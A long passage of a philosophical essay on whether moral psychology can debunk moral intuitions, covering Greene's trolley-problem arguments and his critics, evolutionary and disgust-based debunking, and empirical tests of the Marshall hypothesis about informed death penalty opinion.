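Personal force explains only some of the objections to sacrificing the man. Of every 100 people, 67 rejected pushing him with the pole and 41 rejected opening the trapdoor from nearby. If nobody who accepted the pole would have rejected the trapdoor, force explains 26 of the 67 rejections, and the other 41 people would have objected anyway. Even with a distant switch, 37 percent objected to dropping him, and personal force can't be why. Perhaps they thought it wrong to use him as a tool, in which case Greene's argument doesn't undermine their verdict.

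Greene (2014), in *Beyond point-and-shoot morality*, calls this way of arguing the direct route from cognitive science to ethics. His first example is about juries. In his second, a brother and sister who were separated as children fall in love as adults and take precautions against having a child with a genetic disease. Many people condemn them. Greene concludes that we ought not to condemn the couple if the emotion behind this condemnation evolved to prevent birth defects, birth defects are no special risk in this case, and there is no other reason to condemn them.

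Lott (2016), in *Moral Implications from Cognitive (Neuro)Science?*, replies that the evolutionary explanation of the emotion makes no difference to whether people should condemn the couple. If there is a good reason to condemn them, it holds wherever the emotion came from, and if there is none, people should stop condemning them anyway. Greene had anticipated a similar objection, and answered that ruling out additional reasons only prevents people from using them to avoid the explanation of their feeling.

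Lott's reply works against anyone who thinks a feeling of wrongness is no evidence until someone finds a reason behind it. But many philosophers give intuitions some weight from the start, as Rawls did with considered judgments. For them, the feeling is itself a reason to think the couple did wrong, and learning its origin could remove that reason. The same holds for Footbridge, where many people are sure that pushing is wrong but can't say why.

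### Emotion, shortcuts and evolution

Berker first rejects three cruder arguments that readers may find in Greene and in Peter Singer, who used Greene's research to argue against deontological intuitions. He then turns to the argument about irrelevant factors.

One argument is that we should dismiss deontological intuitions because emotions drive them. Berker objects that this gives no reason to think emotions are less reliable than reasoning, and a long philosophical tradition treats emotions as a way of noticing what matters. The brain data also don't consistently link emotion to deontological answers. In a larger scanning study from 2004, activity in the posterior cingulate, an area associated with emotion, accompanied consequentialist answers to personal dilemmas. Greene replies that the area is involved in many other tasks, and that this was one ambiguous result among 43.

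Another argument is that emotional responses are heuristics, rules of thumb that often misfire. Psychologists can identify bad heuristics in judgments of probability because mathematics supplies the right answers. People don't agree on the right answers about trolley cases, so calling the response to Footbridge a bad heuristic assumes what Greene would have to prove. Berker adds that people who reach consequentialist verdicts probably take shortcuts too, rather than working out every consequence of an act.

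Singer and Greene also suggest that our ancestors evolved a strong aversion to hitting and pushing long before anyone could kill by throwing a switch. But evolution shaped our capacities for consequentialist thinking and mathematics too. If an evolutionary origin were enough to discredit a judgment, it would discredit the science the argument relies on.

Greene agrees that a moral judgment's emotional, heuristic or evolutionary origins don't prove deductively that it is mistaken. He still thinks they make it more likely that the judgment responds to something irrelevant. That seems plausible, but it is a reason to investigate the judgment rather than reject it. Only evidence that the judgment does respond to something irrelevant would count against it.

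### Berker's objections to the main argument

The conclusion of Berker's version of the main argument is that deontological intuitions, unlike consequentialist ones, have no genuine normative force. Greene accepts most of this version but prefers a weaker conclusion, that the results cast doubt on deontological judgments without casting the same doubt on consequentialist ones. Berker has four worries about the argument, and the weaker conclusion helps with only some of them.

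To begin with, Berker doubts that Greene has found the factor that deontological intuitions respond to. The 2001 definition of a personal dilemma failed. Frances Kamm had described a case in which five people sit on a giant turntable in the trolley's path. Pushing the turntable swings them to safety but rams it into a bystander and kills him. This meets the definition of a personal harm, yet Kamm thinks it permissible. Greene now says the definition was clearly wrong. Berker suspects that personal force will fail as well, because people might object just as much if Joe got the man off the bridge by threatening him with a knife, threatening his family, or tricking him into stepping backwards.

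Greene answers that he claimed personal force changed verdicts in the cases his team tested, not that it was the only thing people object to. Verdicts on cases involving knives and tricks can't refute that narrower claim. This defends his empirical premise well but weakens his conclusion. If people would reject a threat as firmly as a push, their objection can rest on something other than force, and nobody has shown that this other factor is irrelevant.

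Berker also worries that the factor may look relevant once it is described correctly. Objecting to a killing because it is "up close and personal" sounds much more arbitrary than objecting because the killer started a new threat to someone's life instead of redirecting an old one, which is roughly the 2001 definition. Berker accuses Greene of testing one description and then inviting readers to dismiss the other. Greene replies that this is a doubt about the empirical premise, since it suggests that something else varied along with personal force. He thinks comparing the pole and trapdoor cases removes the doubt. In both cases Joe stands beside the man, starts a new threat and uses him to stop the trolley, so none of these can explain why approval almost doubled.

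A defender of deontology could also use the same method to argue that consequentialist verdicts are the faulty ones, because they ignore things that matter, such as that the person who dies is not one of the people who benefit. Greene's answer relies on the dual-process theory. People who reach consequentialist verdicts on trolley cases do so by counting deaths, and the count is the same whether the person is pushed with a pole or dropped through a trapdoor, so this reasoning can't explain why judgments vary with personal force. These people can also explain their verdicts, while people who object to pushing often can't. Greene adds that deontologists can't give up on intuitions, because they build their theories to fit them.

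This shows that consequentialist reasoning doesn't respond to personal force, but Berker objected that it may leave out something else that matters. Someone who counts only deaths would judge pushing a man who volunteers the same as pushing a man who begs for his life. If consent matters, that is a defect, just as it is a defect for a donor to ignore the number of victims when the number matters. Greene admits that deontological thinking might be generally right and merely "imperfectly implemented" in people's intuitions. To address that possibility, he turns to the indirect route, an argument about moral problems that people have too little experience to judge by instinct. He also predicts that science will eventually show that every influence leading people away from consequentialism is one they would all call irrelevant, but personal force is only one such influence, in one family of cases.

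Berker considers his last worry the most pressing. He says the main argument would be just as good without any neuroscience. It would be no weaker if the word "emotional" were deleted, or if one part of the brain produced both kinds of verdict. The argument depends on which features of the case affect the verdict and whether those features are relevant, and brain scans can't settle the second question.

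Berker illustrates this with what he takes to be the best case for neuroscience. Suppose a brain area that becomes active whenever people make some obvious logical error also becomes active when they have a certain moral intuition. He would take this only as a reason to check whether the intuition rested on the same confusion. If it did, he would abandon the intuition because of the confusion, not because of the brain activity.

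Greene replies that Berker conflates the claim that the argument needs a moral premise science can't supply with the claim that the science contributes nothing. The first claim is true, but the second doesn't follow from it, just as it doesn't in the case of the juries. Greene agrees that brain scans aren't essential, but says they matter because they support the dual-process theory, which he needs to discredit deontological verdicts without also discrediting consequentialist ones.

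Greene and Berker are closer than the tone of their exchange suggests. The experiment with the pole and the trapdoor used paper questionnaires, and without it nobody could have been confident that personal force affected people's judgments and touch did not. The argument about force therefore depends on psychological evidence, though Berker was right that it doesn't depend on brain scans.

### Force used on purpose

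The premise that personal force is morally irrelevant seems plausible when people consider force alone. Cushman and Greene (2011) report that people who recognise the role of force in their own verdicts often reject it as irrelevant. One participant suspected that pulling a line had only seemed more passive. Even Berker says that no reasonable philosopher would think it matters whether someone kills with bare hands or from a distance. Bruni (2013), in *Experimental moral psychology and its normative implications*, objects that judgments about which factors are relevant are often deeply controversial, and that Greene needs to defend his judgment rather than assume it.

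The experiments give a reason to take Bruni's objection seriously. Force changed people's verdicts when Joe used it on purpose, but made no reliable difference when he knocked the man off the bridge in passing. People may therefore be responding to the deliberate use of force against someone, which could matter even to a person who thinks muscular force is irrelevant in itself. Adam Feltz and Joshua May found further evidence for this in 2017, when they pooled 101 studies with about 24,000 participants. People judged a harm more harshly when it was a means than when it was a side effect, but the difference depended largely on whether the agent caused the harm through personal contact.

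Defenders of the Footbridge verdict can reply that harm of this kind resembles battery, the legal term for intentional and unwanted contact with another person's body. The legal scholar John Mikhail has used this concept to explain verdicts on trolley cases. It makes the verdict seem much more defensible than an aversion to using muscular force does, since most people think it is especially wrong to physically attack someone who has done nothing to deserve it.

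But it makes little legal difference whether an attacker uses his own muscular force. A man who shoots someone commits battery, and so, presumably, does a man who drops someone through a trapdoor into the path of a trolley. The comparison may help to justify different verdicts on Switch and Footbridge, but not on the pole and the trapdoor. To justify those, a defender would have to claim that an intentional killing is worse when the killer pushes the victim himself. Being willing to push someone might reveal a more callous person, but the participants were judging whether Joe's act was acceptable, and the victim dies against his will either way.

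Accepting the trapdoor and rejecting the pole only because of force is therefore hard to defend. Victor Kumar and Richmond Campbell similarly argued in 2012 that Greene's findings, if accurate, undermine attempts to reconcile people's opposing verdicts on trolley cases, but that his attempt to debunk deontology fails. A person who learns that only force separates her verdicts could decide that Joe may use the pole, as Greene would like, or that he may not use the trapdoor. Judith Jarvis Thomson, who gave the trolley problem its name, eventually took the stricter view of Switch too, arguing in 2008 that a bystander may not turn the trolley towards the one man.

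## Greene's argument from unfamiliar problems, and how far debunking can reach

Someone who accepts using the trapdoor but rejects using the pole, only because the pole involves personal force, still has to decide which verdict to give up. Greene's indirect argument would settle this without requiring her to judge any particular factor irrelevant.

Greene compares automatic emotional responses to a camera's automatic settings, and controlled reasoning to its manual mode. As Lott sets it out, the argument runs roughly like this:

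1. Automatic responses work well only where trial and error has shaped them.
2. People have too little evolutionary, cultural or personal experience of some moral problems for this to have happened. Greene calls these problems unfamiliar.
3. So on unfamiliar problems people should rely less on automatic responses and more on reasoning. (normative premise)
4. Automatic responses tend to support deontological verdicts, and reasoning tends to support consequentialist ones. (empirical premise)
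5. So on unfamiliar problems deontological verdicts deserve less trust.

The trial and error can be our ancestors', as with the fear of snakes, or our culture's, as when someone fears guns although no gun has ever hurt her. It can also be our own, as with the fear of hot stoves. Greene says it would be a "cognitive miracle" if we had good moral instincts without any of these.

Greene gives two signs that a problem is unfamiliar. Either it arises from recent cultural change, or people disagree about what to do without seeming to disagree about the nonmoral facts. He thinks climate change, global poverty and the trolley cases are probably unfamiliar problems. But in private life, he thinks people should nearly always follow the conventional moral rules.

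### What counts as good training

Greene (2017), in *The rat-a-gorical imperative*, says that a good intuition requires representative cases to learn from and a good trainer. A good trainer is any source of feedback that matches the values of whoever will finally judge the results. Someone who learns to fish in the Caribbean may be prepared for the Mediterranean but not for ice fishing in Manitoba. Her instructor also has to know which fish are worth catching, which depends on whether she wants to eat them, sell them or enjoy the struggle.

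A long-serving member of the kidney panel may have voted on hundreds of patients. The hospital tells her who survived, so her intuitions about survival are well trained. She can't get comparable feedback on which votes were fair. Her colleagues may approve or disapprove, but their reactions mostly teach her to vote as they do. Greene has a similar worry about disputes between groups with different values, where training may just strengthen the values each group started with.

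The indirect route therefore needs less moral knowledge in some cases than in others. If nobody has faced a similar problem before, a learner can doubt people's instincts about it without knowing the right answer. But if people have had plenty of feedback, and the learner doubts their instincts because it thinks the feedback was bad, it needs some idea of what good feedback would have taught them.

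### How unfamiliar a runaway trolley is

In *Neurons and normativity*, Dale (2020) argues that the notion of an unfamiliar problem is too unclear to use. Greene's example of an unfamiliar problem is driving a car for the first time. But a new driver can already judge distances and coordinate her hands and eyes, and she has ridden in cars since childhood. If culture can teach people to fear guns, it can presumably teach them something about traffic. On the other hand, no two decisions are exactly alike, so every problem is unfamiliar in some respect. Dale doubts that anyone could draw a convincing line between familiar and unfamiliar problems.

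Familiarity also varies from person to person. A daughter of climate scientists may have grown up thinking about the earth's long-term future, while her friend has hardly considered it. Greene could let each of them decide how far to trust her own instincts, but Dale replies that people are bad at telling how much of their thinking is automatic.

Greene's argument doesn't seem to need a sharp line between familiar and unfamiliar problems, because we can trust intuitions gradually less as we have less relevant experience. Without that line, though, it is hard to say whether a problem like abortion, which people have argued about for generations, is unfamiliar. Greene's explanation of Footbridge is more specific. In ordinary life, pushing someone off a high place injures or kills them and saves nobody, so an aversion to pushing is a good guide. Footbridge reverses the usual connection between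 the act and its results, because the push saves more people than it kills.

### Intuition as something learned

The philosopher Peter Railton argued in 2014 that intuitions can be much smarter than Greene had suggested. He describes a defence attorney who has strong evidence but senses that she is losing the jury. She drops her usual detached manner, speaks from the heart and wins. Her intuition draws on years of experience that she couldn't have put into words.

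Railton makes the same case for a judgment that many psychologists had treated as irrational. In a story by Jonathan Haidt, much like Greene's example of the separated siblings, an adult brother and sister have sex once, use contraception and come to no harm. Most people who condemn them struggle to say why. Railton thinks the pair took a reckless risk with their relationship and got lucky, and that people's disapproval may be a response to that risk. Kumar and May add that in a 2015 study by Edward Royzman and colleagues, most participants did not seem to believe such behaviour was harmless. So people who can't explain a verdict may still have a good basis for it. This is a problem for Greene, who counted the inability to explain a verdict against people who refuse to push the man.

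Greene once suggested that people's aversion to pushing came from an innate response specific to personal harm. He now accepts that people mostly learn the aversion, through a general system for forming habits. But a response that draws on a lot of experience as it forms can still be rigid when it is triggered. Greene says that your horror at pushing the man remains even when you overrule it.

He bases this on a distinction between model-free and model-based learning. In its simplest form, a model-free learner stores a value $Q(a)$ for each kind of action $a$ and adjusts it after every outcome:

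$$Q(a) \leftarrow Q(a) + \alpha\,[\,r - Q(a)\,]$$

Here $r$ is how good the outcome was and $\alpha$ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the speed of learning. If pushing people has nearly always gone badly, the value of pushing settles well below zero. It is just as low on the footbridge, because the stored value doesn't depend on the five workmen down the track. A model-based learner works out what each act would lead to in the current situation, so it can take the five into account.

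The aversion to pushing someone may reflect past cases of pushing well but still be a poor guide to Footbridge. That is plausible, but if intuitions depend on training, Greene has to examine the training behind each one. Kumar and May accept that intuitions about property rights may get in the way of dealing with extreme inequality. They see no reason to think the same of intuitions about autonomy and self-respect, which arguably identify what was wrong with slavery regardless of its effect on total welfare.

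### Whether consequentialist verdicts come from reasoning

Experiments have also raised doubts about the premise that connects deontology with automatic responses. In an ordinary trolley case, the consequentialist answer is to act and the deontological answer is to do nothing, so someone who refuses to act may be following a rule against killing or may simply be reluctant to do anything. Likewise, as Dale and Gawronski point out, a person who would pull the lever even to save only one person isn't responding to the consequences.

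Bertram Gawronski and colleagues published the CNI model in 2017 to separate these possibilities. They varied whether a moral norm forbids or requires an act, and whether the act does more good than harm. From the answers to all four combinations, the model estimates sensitivity to consequences ($C$), sensitivity to norms ($N$) and a general preference for inaction ($I$), each between 0 and 1. Where a norm forbids the act, the predicted chances that someone chooses to act are:

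$$\begin{aligned}
\text{more good than harm:} \quad & C + (1-C)(1-N)(1-I)\\
\text{more harm than good:} \quad & (1-C)(1-N)(1-I)
\end{aligned}$$

Subtracting one from the other leaves $C$, which a trolley case alone can't reveal. Suppose $C$ is 0.2, $N$ is 0.3 and $I$ is 0.5, so that 48 percent of people act in the trolley-type case. A distraction lowers this to about 42 percent. Either of these changes (the numbers are invented) would explain the fall:

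| | Acts when it does more good than harm | Acts when it does more harm than good |
|---|---|---|
| No distraction | 48% | 28% |
| $I$ rises to 0.6 | 42% | 22% |
| $C$ falls to 0.11 | 42% | 31% |

Greene's theory predicts something like the last row, because distraction should interfere with weighing costs and benefits. According to Dale and Gawronski, two experiments instead found the pattern in the middle row. Distracted people became more reluctant to act, but the consequences influenced them as much as before. Two further experiments tested whether people become more sensitive to norms when they are more personally involved in the act, as they should if emotion drives deontological verdicts. Greater involvement made them less sensitive to norms and, again, more reluctant to act.

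Jonathan Baron and Geoffrey Goodwin replied in 2020 that reluctance to act may explain deontological judgments rather than being an alternative to them. For example, a doctor who follows the rule "first, do no harm" will often do nothing. Dale and Gawronski answer that, on this view, personal involvement strengthens one sort of deontological response while weakening another. They add that a good mood reduces sensitivity to norms without changing the preference for inaction. Greene would have to say that emotion drives reluctance to act in one experiment and respect for norms in the other. This makes it hard to believe that deontological verdicts have a single emotional source. The findings are weaker evidence about how people weigh consequences, because the model describes patterns in people's answers and, as its defenders accept, does not identify the mental processes behind them.

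Bence Bago and Wim De Neys tested the speed of consequentialist answers more directly in 2019. Across four studies, people first answered moral dilemmas under time pressure while holding something else in mind, then answered again with as much time as they liked. In more than 70 percent of the cases where the final answer was consequentialist, the hurried first answer had been too, so there was usually no deontological first answer to correct.

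If saving the greater number is often a gut response too, Greene's rule about unfamiliar problems gives people a reason to distrust it. Greene could reply that people can check this response by counting the lives. But someone who refuses to push the man can also check her response, by asking whether the man agreed to die or whether Joe is using him as a tool.

### Reasoning has to start somewhere

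Greene expects deontological philosophers to object that they reason at length. He answers that their reasoning mainly organises intuitions they already had. He cites the finding that the order in which philosophers saw cases affected whether they accepted the double-effect principle about killing as a means.

Lott objects that philosophers have defended the doctrine without appealing to verdicts on cases. Warren Quinn argued that people who harm someone as a means treat that person as material for their own plans, which violates an ideal of a community of equals where nobody has to serve purposes they can't share. *Has Cognitive Science Debunked Deontology?* (2021) offers a different rationale, based on solidarity, and likewise argues that Greene's attack on intuitions about cases doesn't undermine it. Lott thinks that, whatever psychologists find, the doctrine is defensible if some such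 rationale is good and doubtful if none is.

Lott's reply is stronger here than his similar reply to the direct route, which failed against anyone who gives intuitions some weight from the start. The trolley experiments study people's verdicts on cases, and they don't show where people's attachment to an ideal like Quinn's comes from.

Consequentialists need a starting point too. Greene says that when habits don't help, people can still choose by combining an explicit goal with their understanding of which acts would achieve it. But reasoning about how to save the most lives doesn't establish that saving the most lives is the right goal, or that there should be no limits on how to pursue it. Sackris and Dale conclude that even if the dual-process theory is true, people have no clear grounds for preferring one system to the other. I think most people would agree that this goes too far for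 questions about means, such as the effects of a carbon tax, which nobody should estimate by gut feeling. Their conclusion seems right about goals and limits, which are what consequentialists and deontologists disagree about.

### Whether evolutionary doubts spread

Greene's argument would lower trust in a very large class of moral judgments, while other debunkers challenge all moral judgments. They usually argue that natural selection favoured whatever moral beliefs helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, whether or not those beliefs were true, so it would be a coincidence if they were true.

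Kahane thinks utilitarians can't use this argument only against their opponents, as some would like to. If an evolutionary origin discredits the aversion to pushing people, it also threatens the belief that pain is bad, because animals that minded injury were more likely to survive. In his view, evolutionary arguments can't legitimately be used against some values and not others, because if they work at all, they overturn most of what people value.

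Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer tried in 2012 to limit which moral beliefs evolutionary explanations could discredit. They argued that natural selection explains why people care about their relatives and allies, but not why anyone would believe that a stranger's good matters as much as their own. Kahane replied in 2014 that this belief gives no guidance until someone says what is good for people, and that evolution readily explains beliefs about pleasure and pain. He seems right that utilitarians can't keep their beliefs if an evolutionary origin is enough to discredit a belief.

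Kumar and May deny that it is enough. A parent who punishes a child whenever she makes him angry will still teach her a fair amount of morality if lying, stealing and hitting are what anger him. Similarly, natural selection may have favoured whatever helped groups cooperate, and so produced concern for fairness, reciprocity and the prevention of harm. On most moral theories, those concerns are at least roughly right.

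A debunker can object that this assumes some of the moral beliefs in question. Kumar and May, following Katia Vavova, answer that debunkers need moral assumptions too. If we set aside every belief about what morality is like, then for all we know, morality might require us to stare at the sun all day. We couldn't tell whether evolution had led us towards the truth or away from it.

Greene's indirect route is less exposed to this problem, because he says evolution, like culture and experience, prepared people for some problems and not others. He doesn't treat it as a bad influence in general.

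### The debunker's dilemma

Kumar and May argue that every attempt to debunk a large class of moral beliefs faces the same dilemma. Debunkers have to show that the beliefs are mainly based on some influence and that this influence is bad, but they can make one premise more plausible only by making the other less so. Clearly bad influences, such as the wording of a question or a nearby smell, have too small an effect to be the main basis of most moral beliefs. Evolution and emotion have large effects, but they aren't clearly bad influences.

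They suspect that the trade-off is no accident, because a cause general enough to cover a large class of beliefs, such as "emotion", will help in some cases and mislead in others. They base this diagnosis on four well-known examples and don't claim to have proved that no argument could escape the trade-off. The trade-off also doesn't protect narrower classes of judgment from debunking. Racial bias, for example, might have little to do with most people's moral beliefs but still decide many verdicts about how much blame a defendant deserves.

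In *Selective Debunking Arguments, Folk Psychology, and Empirical Moral Psychology*, Kelly tries to work at this smaller scale, discrediting the moral authority of disgust but not emotion or moral intuition in general. On his account, disgust combines two mechanisms, one that protected our ancestors from poisonous food and one that protected them from disease and parasites. It later became attached to social norms and the boundaries between groups, but it kept its old features. A fear of contamination is useful around sick people, but much less useful when it makes someone feel that an outsider has tainted a place by entering it.

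Kelly also points out that disgust errs on the side of caution. Suppose one meal in 100 is contaminated, and people feel disgust at 99 percent of contaminated meals and 30 percent of safe ones. About 97 percent of the meals that disgust them will be safe, but the reaction may still be worth having if eating one contaminated meal could kill. Disgust is also still evidence of contamination, because a contaminated meal is 3.3 times as likely to cause it as a safe one. So frequent false alarms don't debunk disgust by themselves. By Bourget and Mendelovici's test, Kelly would have to show that wrong acts are no more likely to disgust people than permissible ones.

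His best evidence for this is that disgust varies so much between people and cultures. When one side in a dispute about human cloning or same-sex marriage feels disgust and the other doesn't, the feeling can't show which side is right. That seems correct about disputed practices, but it is less convincing for cheating and hypocrisy, which Kumar and May mention among the things many people find disgusting. They reply that learning can make disgust respond to things that matter morally, so even Kelly's narrower target may be too broad.

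Kelly admits that he has no general test for when a psychological mechanism is "problematic", and recommends judging each one separately. He compares disgust with people's untrained sense of physics. Many people expect an object dropped from a plane to land directly below the point of release, but it travels forward as it falls. Bombardiers have to learn to ignore this expectation, and they can check it by seeing where the bombs land. Kelly has no similar way to check disgust. He imagines someone who is disgusted by every wrong act and by no other act, and says that even her verdicts would be justified by whatever standard shows that her disgust is accurate. If she knew her record, she could surely rely on the feeling as people rely on a thermometer, but somebody would first have to establish which acts are wrong without using disgust.

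## Judgments that rest on false factual beliefs

A factual belief is easier to check than a feeling of disgust, because people who disagree about morality can often agree that a factual claim is false. Suppose a voter supports the death penalty and says that executions frighten other people out of committing murder. A critic who thinks her judgment rests on a mistake could argue in four steps:

1. She believes a factual claim F, that executions deter murder.
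2. F is false.
3. Her verdict depends on F.
4. If someone corrects F and changes nothing else, her verdict changes. (This is the test of step 3.)

The critic can check the first step by asking her. The second is a question for criminologists, and in this example the critic can't establish it. In 2012 a committee of the US National Research Council reviewed more than thirty years of research and concluded that the studies didn't show whether capital punishment lowers the murder rate, raises it or makes no difference. So the voter's belief lacks support, but nobody has shown that it is false. The critic can only tell her that she shouldn't be so confident.

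The third step needs separate evidence, because people often cite beliefs that barely affect their verdicts. In a study published in 1983, Phoebe Ellsworth and Lee Ross surveyed 500 Californians about the death penalty. Most said they would keep their view even if they were wrong about deterrence. They may have misjudged themselves, which is why the fourth step matters.

Suppose the voter does change her mind. Her old verdict may still be true, because executions might be justified by something she never considered. It depends on how F supported the verdict. She thought deterrence was enough to justify executions, and from the failure of one sufficient reason nothing follows about whether there are others. A juror who votes to execute a man because she thinks he committed the murder is in a different position. She presumably also thinks that executing him is right *only if* he did it. If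 V is the verdict, the two cases look like this:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{voter:}\quad & F \Rightarrow V \ \text{ and } \ \neg F, \ \text{ so nothing follows about } V\\
\text{juror:}\quad & V \Rightarrow F \ \text{ and } \ \neg F, \ \text{ so } \neg V
\end{aligned}$$

If the man is innocent, the juror's own principle implies that her verdict is false. Correcting a factual belief refutes a verdict only in cases like hers, where the verdict can't be right unless the belief is true. In other cases, the correction can at most debunk the verdict, which means removing its justification without showing that it is false.

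### The Marshall hypothesis

The best-known claim that a moral judgment depends on ignorance comes from US Supreme Court justice Thurgood Marshall. In *Furman v. Georgia*, Marshall (1972) agreed with four other justices that the death penalty, as states then applied it, was cruel and unusual punishment, which the US Constitution forbids. The Court had earlier tied the meaning of "cruel and unusual" to society's standards of decency, and many Americans supported the death penalty. Marshall thought their current opinions were the wrong measure of those standards. He wrote that citizens knew almost nothing about capital punishment and would find it "shocking, unjust, and unacceptable" if they were fully informed. The facts he meant included the lack of proof that it deters murder, its high cost, its unequal use against poor and black defendants, and the danger of executing innocent people.

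Four years later, after many states had passed new death penalty laws, Marshall wrote in *Gregg v. Georgia* that even these laws could not be conclusive, because the public that supported them was uninformed.

He made one exception, for people who supported the death penalty as retribution, because he thought information would not sway them. But he also thought retribution alone was not a legitimate reason to execute anyone, which is a moral claim that no survey could test.

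Sarat and Vidmar (1976), in *Public Opinion, the Death Penalty, and the Eighth Amendment*, tested the rest of the hypothesis on 181 randomly chosen residents of Amherst, Massachusetts. Clarke, Lambert and Whitt (2001) review the study's design in *Executing the Innocent*. Participants answered questions about the death penalty and then read one of four essays. One essay covered the weakness of the case for deterrence, and another covered discrimination, botched executions and the psychological effects of years on death row. A third combined these two, and the control group read about something else. Support for the death penalty fell substantially among people who read about it, but most still did not oppose it. Support hardly changed among people who strongly endorsed retribution.

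Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021), in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, want to predict what people would judge if they were better informed. They take as a model Marshall's hypothesis that informed people would reject the death penalty, and they say that the Amherst study confirmed it. That overstates the result, since most participants didn't reject the death penalty. A defender of Marshall could reply that nobody becomes fully informed by reading one essay in an hour-long experiment.

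Later researchers therefore gave people more information. Vidmar and Dittenhoffer (1981), in *Informed Public Opinion and Death Penalty Attitudes*, had Canadian students read a 3,500-word essay and further material in the library, then discuss it in groups. Opposition to the death penalty rose from about 33 to 71 percent, while a control group became slightly more supportive of it. But the study had only 39 participants and did not randomly assign them to the informed and control groups. The percentages would fit an informed group of 21, in which case the shift amounts to eight people.

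Bohm, Clark and Aveni (1991), in *Knowledge and death penalty opinion*, studied 190 students in Alabama who took a forty-hour course on the death penalty. Support fell modestly, but most of the students still favoured the death penalty at the end. They had known little beforehand, as Marshall expected, and those who strongly endorsed retribution hardly changed their opinions. Lee, Bohm and Pazzani (2014), in *Knowledge And Death Penalty Opinion*, again found strong support for both claims. When Bohm followed up former students some years after their courses, their opinions had tended to return to what they had been before.

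One experiment went against Marshall altogether. Kennedy-Kollar (2008), in *The Effect of Biased Information on the Malleability of Death Penalty Opinion*, gave 187 students a lecture that presented only material for the death penalty or only material against it. Support rose in both groups. Students who had opposed the death penalty became less opposed whichever lecture they heard, and those who had supported it showed no reliable change. No comparison group heard an unrelated lecture, so it is hard to say why the opponents changed. Their first answers may have been more extreme than their usual views.

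Kennedy-Kollar also objects that Marshall assumed there was a single knowable truth about the death penalty, and that people would oppose executions once they learned it. *Testing the Marshall Hypothesis and its Antithesis* (Kennedy-Kollar and Mandery, 2010) avoids that assumption and looks for changes in opinion both toward and away from support for the death penalty.

Harmon, Falco and Taylor (2022), in *The Impact of Specific Knowledge on Death Penalty Opinion*, surveyed 122 students before and after a semester-long course. Greater knowledge, especially about cost, deterrence and the race of victims, was associated with greater opposition to the death penalty. To the researchers' surprise, knowledge about the conviction of innocent people made no reliable difference.

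That result is surprising because innocence ought to matter even to people who care only about retribution. As Clarke and colleagues point out, a retributivist thinks that murderers deserve to die, which gives her no reason to execute someone who isn't a murderer. They cite research that found one exonerated death row prisoner for every five to seven executions. In their small pilot study, most participants supported the death penalty less strongly after reading about wrongful convictions, but few changed their views dramatically. A retributivist could also accept all of these facts, conclude that courts need better evidence before they sentence anyone to death, and still think that murderers deserve to die.

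The studies back Marshall's claim that most people know little about the death penalty, and they suggest that learning more about it often reduces support a little. They don't show that support as a whole depends on ignorance.

### Changing one belief at a time

A person who reads about a botched execution may learn something, but she may also just feel sick. If she then turns against the death penalty, researchers can't tell whether she did so because a false belief was corrected. To find out, they would have to change the belief without changing anything else that affects her judgment.

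Suppose they randomly assign people to read an essay about deterrence or one about gardening. Afterwards 40 percent of the first group believe that executions deter murder, compared with 60 percent of the second. Support for the death penalty is 50 percent in the first group and 55 percent in the second. Dividing one difference by the other gives

$$\frac{55-50}{60-40} = \frac{5}{20} = 0.25.$$

On balance, a quarter of the people who stopped believing in deterrence also stopped supporting the death penalty. This estimate assumes that the essay made nobody more likely to believe in deterrence, and that it affected support only by changing that belief. If the essay also described a botched execution, that description might account for the entire five-point drop in support.

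Ingar Haaland and Christopher Roth came fairly close to this design in an experiment on immigration published in 2020. They asked a large representative sample of Americans how immigration affects jobs and wages. Some then read about research on the Mariel boatlift of 1980, which brought a sudden wave of Cuban immigrants to Miami, apparently without harming local workers. These participants became less likely to think that immigration harms workers, more supportive of immigration, and more willing to sign a real petition.

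The belief the researchers changed may not have been false. The economist George Borjas has argued that the boatlift substantially lowered the wages of the least educated workers in Miami. If he is right, some participants may have exchanged a true belief for a false one. The experiment would still show that their support for immigration depended partly on what they believed about wages.

Americans tend to greatly overestimate how many immigrants live in their country. In seven survey experiments reported in 2019, Daniel Hopkins, John Sides and Jack Citrin told people the true figure. Participants lowered their estimates, but their attitudes to immigration hardly changed.

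The two results are compatible. A worker who fears for her wages has a reason to care how immigration affects them. Learning that immigrants make up 13 percent of the population rather than 30 doesn't address that fear, and it need not change her mind if she objects to immigration because of crime or the cost of public services. In 2020 Alexis Grigorieff, Roth and Diego Ubfal reported that people's attitudes improved when they were given statistics about immigrants' characteristics, including their rates of unemployment and imprisonment, as well as their numbers. Numbers alone had little effect in their research too. So when correcting a false belief doesn't change someone's moral judgment, a critic can conclude that the judgment didn't depend on that belief, but it may still depend on another false one.

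### Beliefs that people adopt to fit a verdict

Hopkins and his colleagues suggest that overestimating the number of immigrants may be a result of disliking immigration rather than a cause of it. In 2013, Brittany Liu and Peter Ditto published evidence that moral views can influence factual beliefs in this way, on the death penalty and other issues. The more immoral people thought an act was in itself, the less good and the more harm they expected it to do. Either belief could have caused the other, so in another experiment Liu and Ditto had people read essays arguing that capital punishment was inherently moral or inherently immoral. The essays gave no information about its harms or benefits, but they still changed what people believed about them.

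This could explain why so many of Ellsworth and Ross's participants said they would keep their view of the death penalty whatever they learned about deterrence. Someone who thinks that murderers deserve to die may easily come to believe that executing them saves lives. Her factual belief then depends on her verdict, so correcting the belief may not change the verdict. She may also resist the correction. In 1979 Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper showed the same mixed evidence about deterrence to 24 supporters and 24 opponents of the death penalty, and each side reported becoming more convinced of its own position. This reaction seems to be less common than people once thought. Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock looked for it in three survey experiments, under conditions that should have encouraged it, and found no sign of it.

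Supporters of the death penalty tend to believe that it deters crime, but a learner studying records of people's opinions can't conclude from this alone that they would give up their support if they gave up the belief. An experiment that changes the belief can test whether they would. If their support changes too, it doesn't matter to a critic whether wishful thinking originally produced the belief.

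### Doubting the facts of a story

In a thought experiment, the author decides what the facts are, but readers may not believe them. Jonathan Haidt's story about a brother and sister who have sex once and come to no harm is the most obvious example. In a study from 2000, Haidt, Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy asked students whether the pair had done wrong and challenged the reasons they gave. If a student mentioned birth defects, the interviewer could point out that the pair had used contraception. Many students ran out of reasons but still said it was wrong. Haidt called this moral dumbfounding, and many psychologists took it as evidence that people make up reasons for judgments they have already reached by intuition.

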